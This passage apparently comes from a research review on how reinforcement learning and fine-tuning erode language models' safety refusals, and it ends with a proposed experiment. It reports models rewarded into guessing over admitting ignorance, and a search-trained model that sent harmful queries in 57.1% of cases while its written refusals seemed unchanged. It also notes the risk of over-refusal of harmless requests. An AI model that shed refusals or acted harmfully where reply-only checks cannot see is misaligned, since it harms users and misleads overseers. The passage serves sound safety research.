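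*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also changes the safety training. Because it treats refusals as outliers among a model's responses, it trains models to explain how and why a request is harmful instead of simply refusing. Studies that start from different models may therefore reach different conclusions about safety even when their later training is the same.

### Rewards that favor answering

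Some rewards favor answering a request over declining it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics with PPO. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. But every problem in the standard training had an answer, so this reply always earned zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earned 0.05 on average, so guessing was the better policy.

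After standard training, the models answered "I don't know" to only 0% to 16% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model and the test. Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. With this change, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave that answer to 79% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 0% after standard training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so for 85% instead of 8%, but a 1.5B mathematics model did so for only 4%. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few points.

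Both versions trained on the model's own samples, so on-policy sampling did not preserve the model's tendency to admit ignorance when the reward favored guessing. The experiment nearly isolates the effect of the reward, but it also changed some of the prompts. Admitting ignorance is also different from refusing a harmful request, and a model could stop doing one while still doing the other.

The evidence on harmful requests is mixed. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach chat models to answer harmless questions with a search engine. On harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within a point of the originals, at about 92% for Qwen and 97% for Llama. But the trained Llama model sent harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases with web search. Yang and colleagues argue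 that the reward favors queries that closely match the user's request, whereas earlier safety training had taught the models to redirect harmful requests. A test that scores only the written reply could miss these queries.

Rewarding helpfulness can create a similar conflict. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that GRPO on general helpfulness data made their model less safe, and that the versions that gained slightly more helpfulness also lost more safety.

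The theory from Cho and colleagues also allows for this. Their worst-case bound on the change in safety uses a measure of distance called the χ² divergence. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 95% of the time but earns a reward only for complying, the bound is about 4.4 when β is 0.05. Safety can't change by more than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible change.

SFT can also push a model toward compliance. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer harmless requests it tended to refuse made its responses to harmful prompts much more harmful, while fine-tuning on two other datasets changed them far less. The paper attributes the damage to the direction of the change, from caution toward ordinary answering. The relevant difference between training sets may therefore be how often they teach a model to answer requests it used to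 decline, regardless of who wrote the answers.

### The missing experiment

Answering part of this question may not require training new models. Chen et al. and Joshi et al. have already run both safety tests on their GRPO models, so publishing the score for each test separately would show whether refusals follow the same pattern as the average.

A fuller experiment would start from a chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests and run the comparison proposed earlier, with SFT, Iterative-SFT, REINFORCE and GRPO at matched learning rates. It would run GRPO with no KL penalty, with the usual penalty measured on new-task prompts, and with a penalty measured on a separate set of harmful prompts that earn no reward. If only the last version preserved refusals, the choice of prompts for the penalty would matter more than whether a penalty was used.

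The experiment should include two new tasks, which could be mathematics and a task where the reward favors answering, such as search or general helpfulness. Mathematics alone would miss the conflict between reward and refusal. On-policy sampling might protect refusals when the model trains on mathematics but help to remove them when it trains on the other task.

The researchers would have to report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise look safe. They would also need repeated runs. At a score of about 77% on WildGuardTest's 1,725 prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so a single pair of runs could easily miss a real loss of 2 points.
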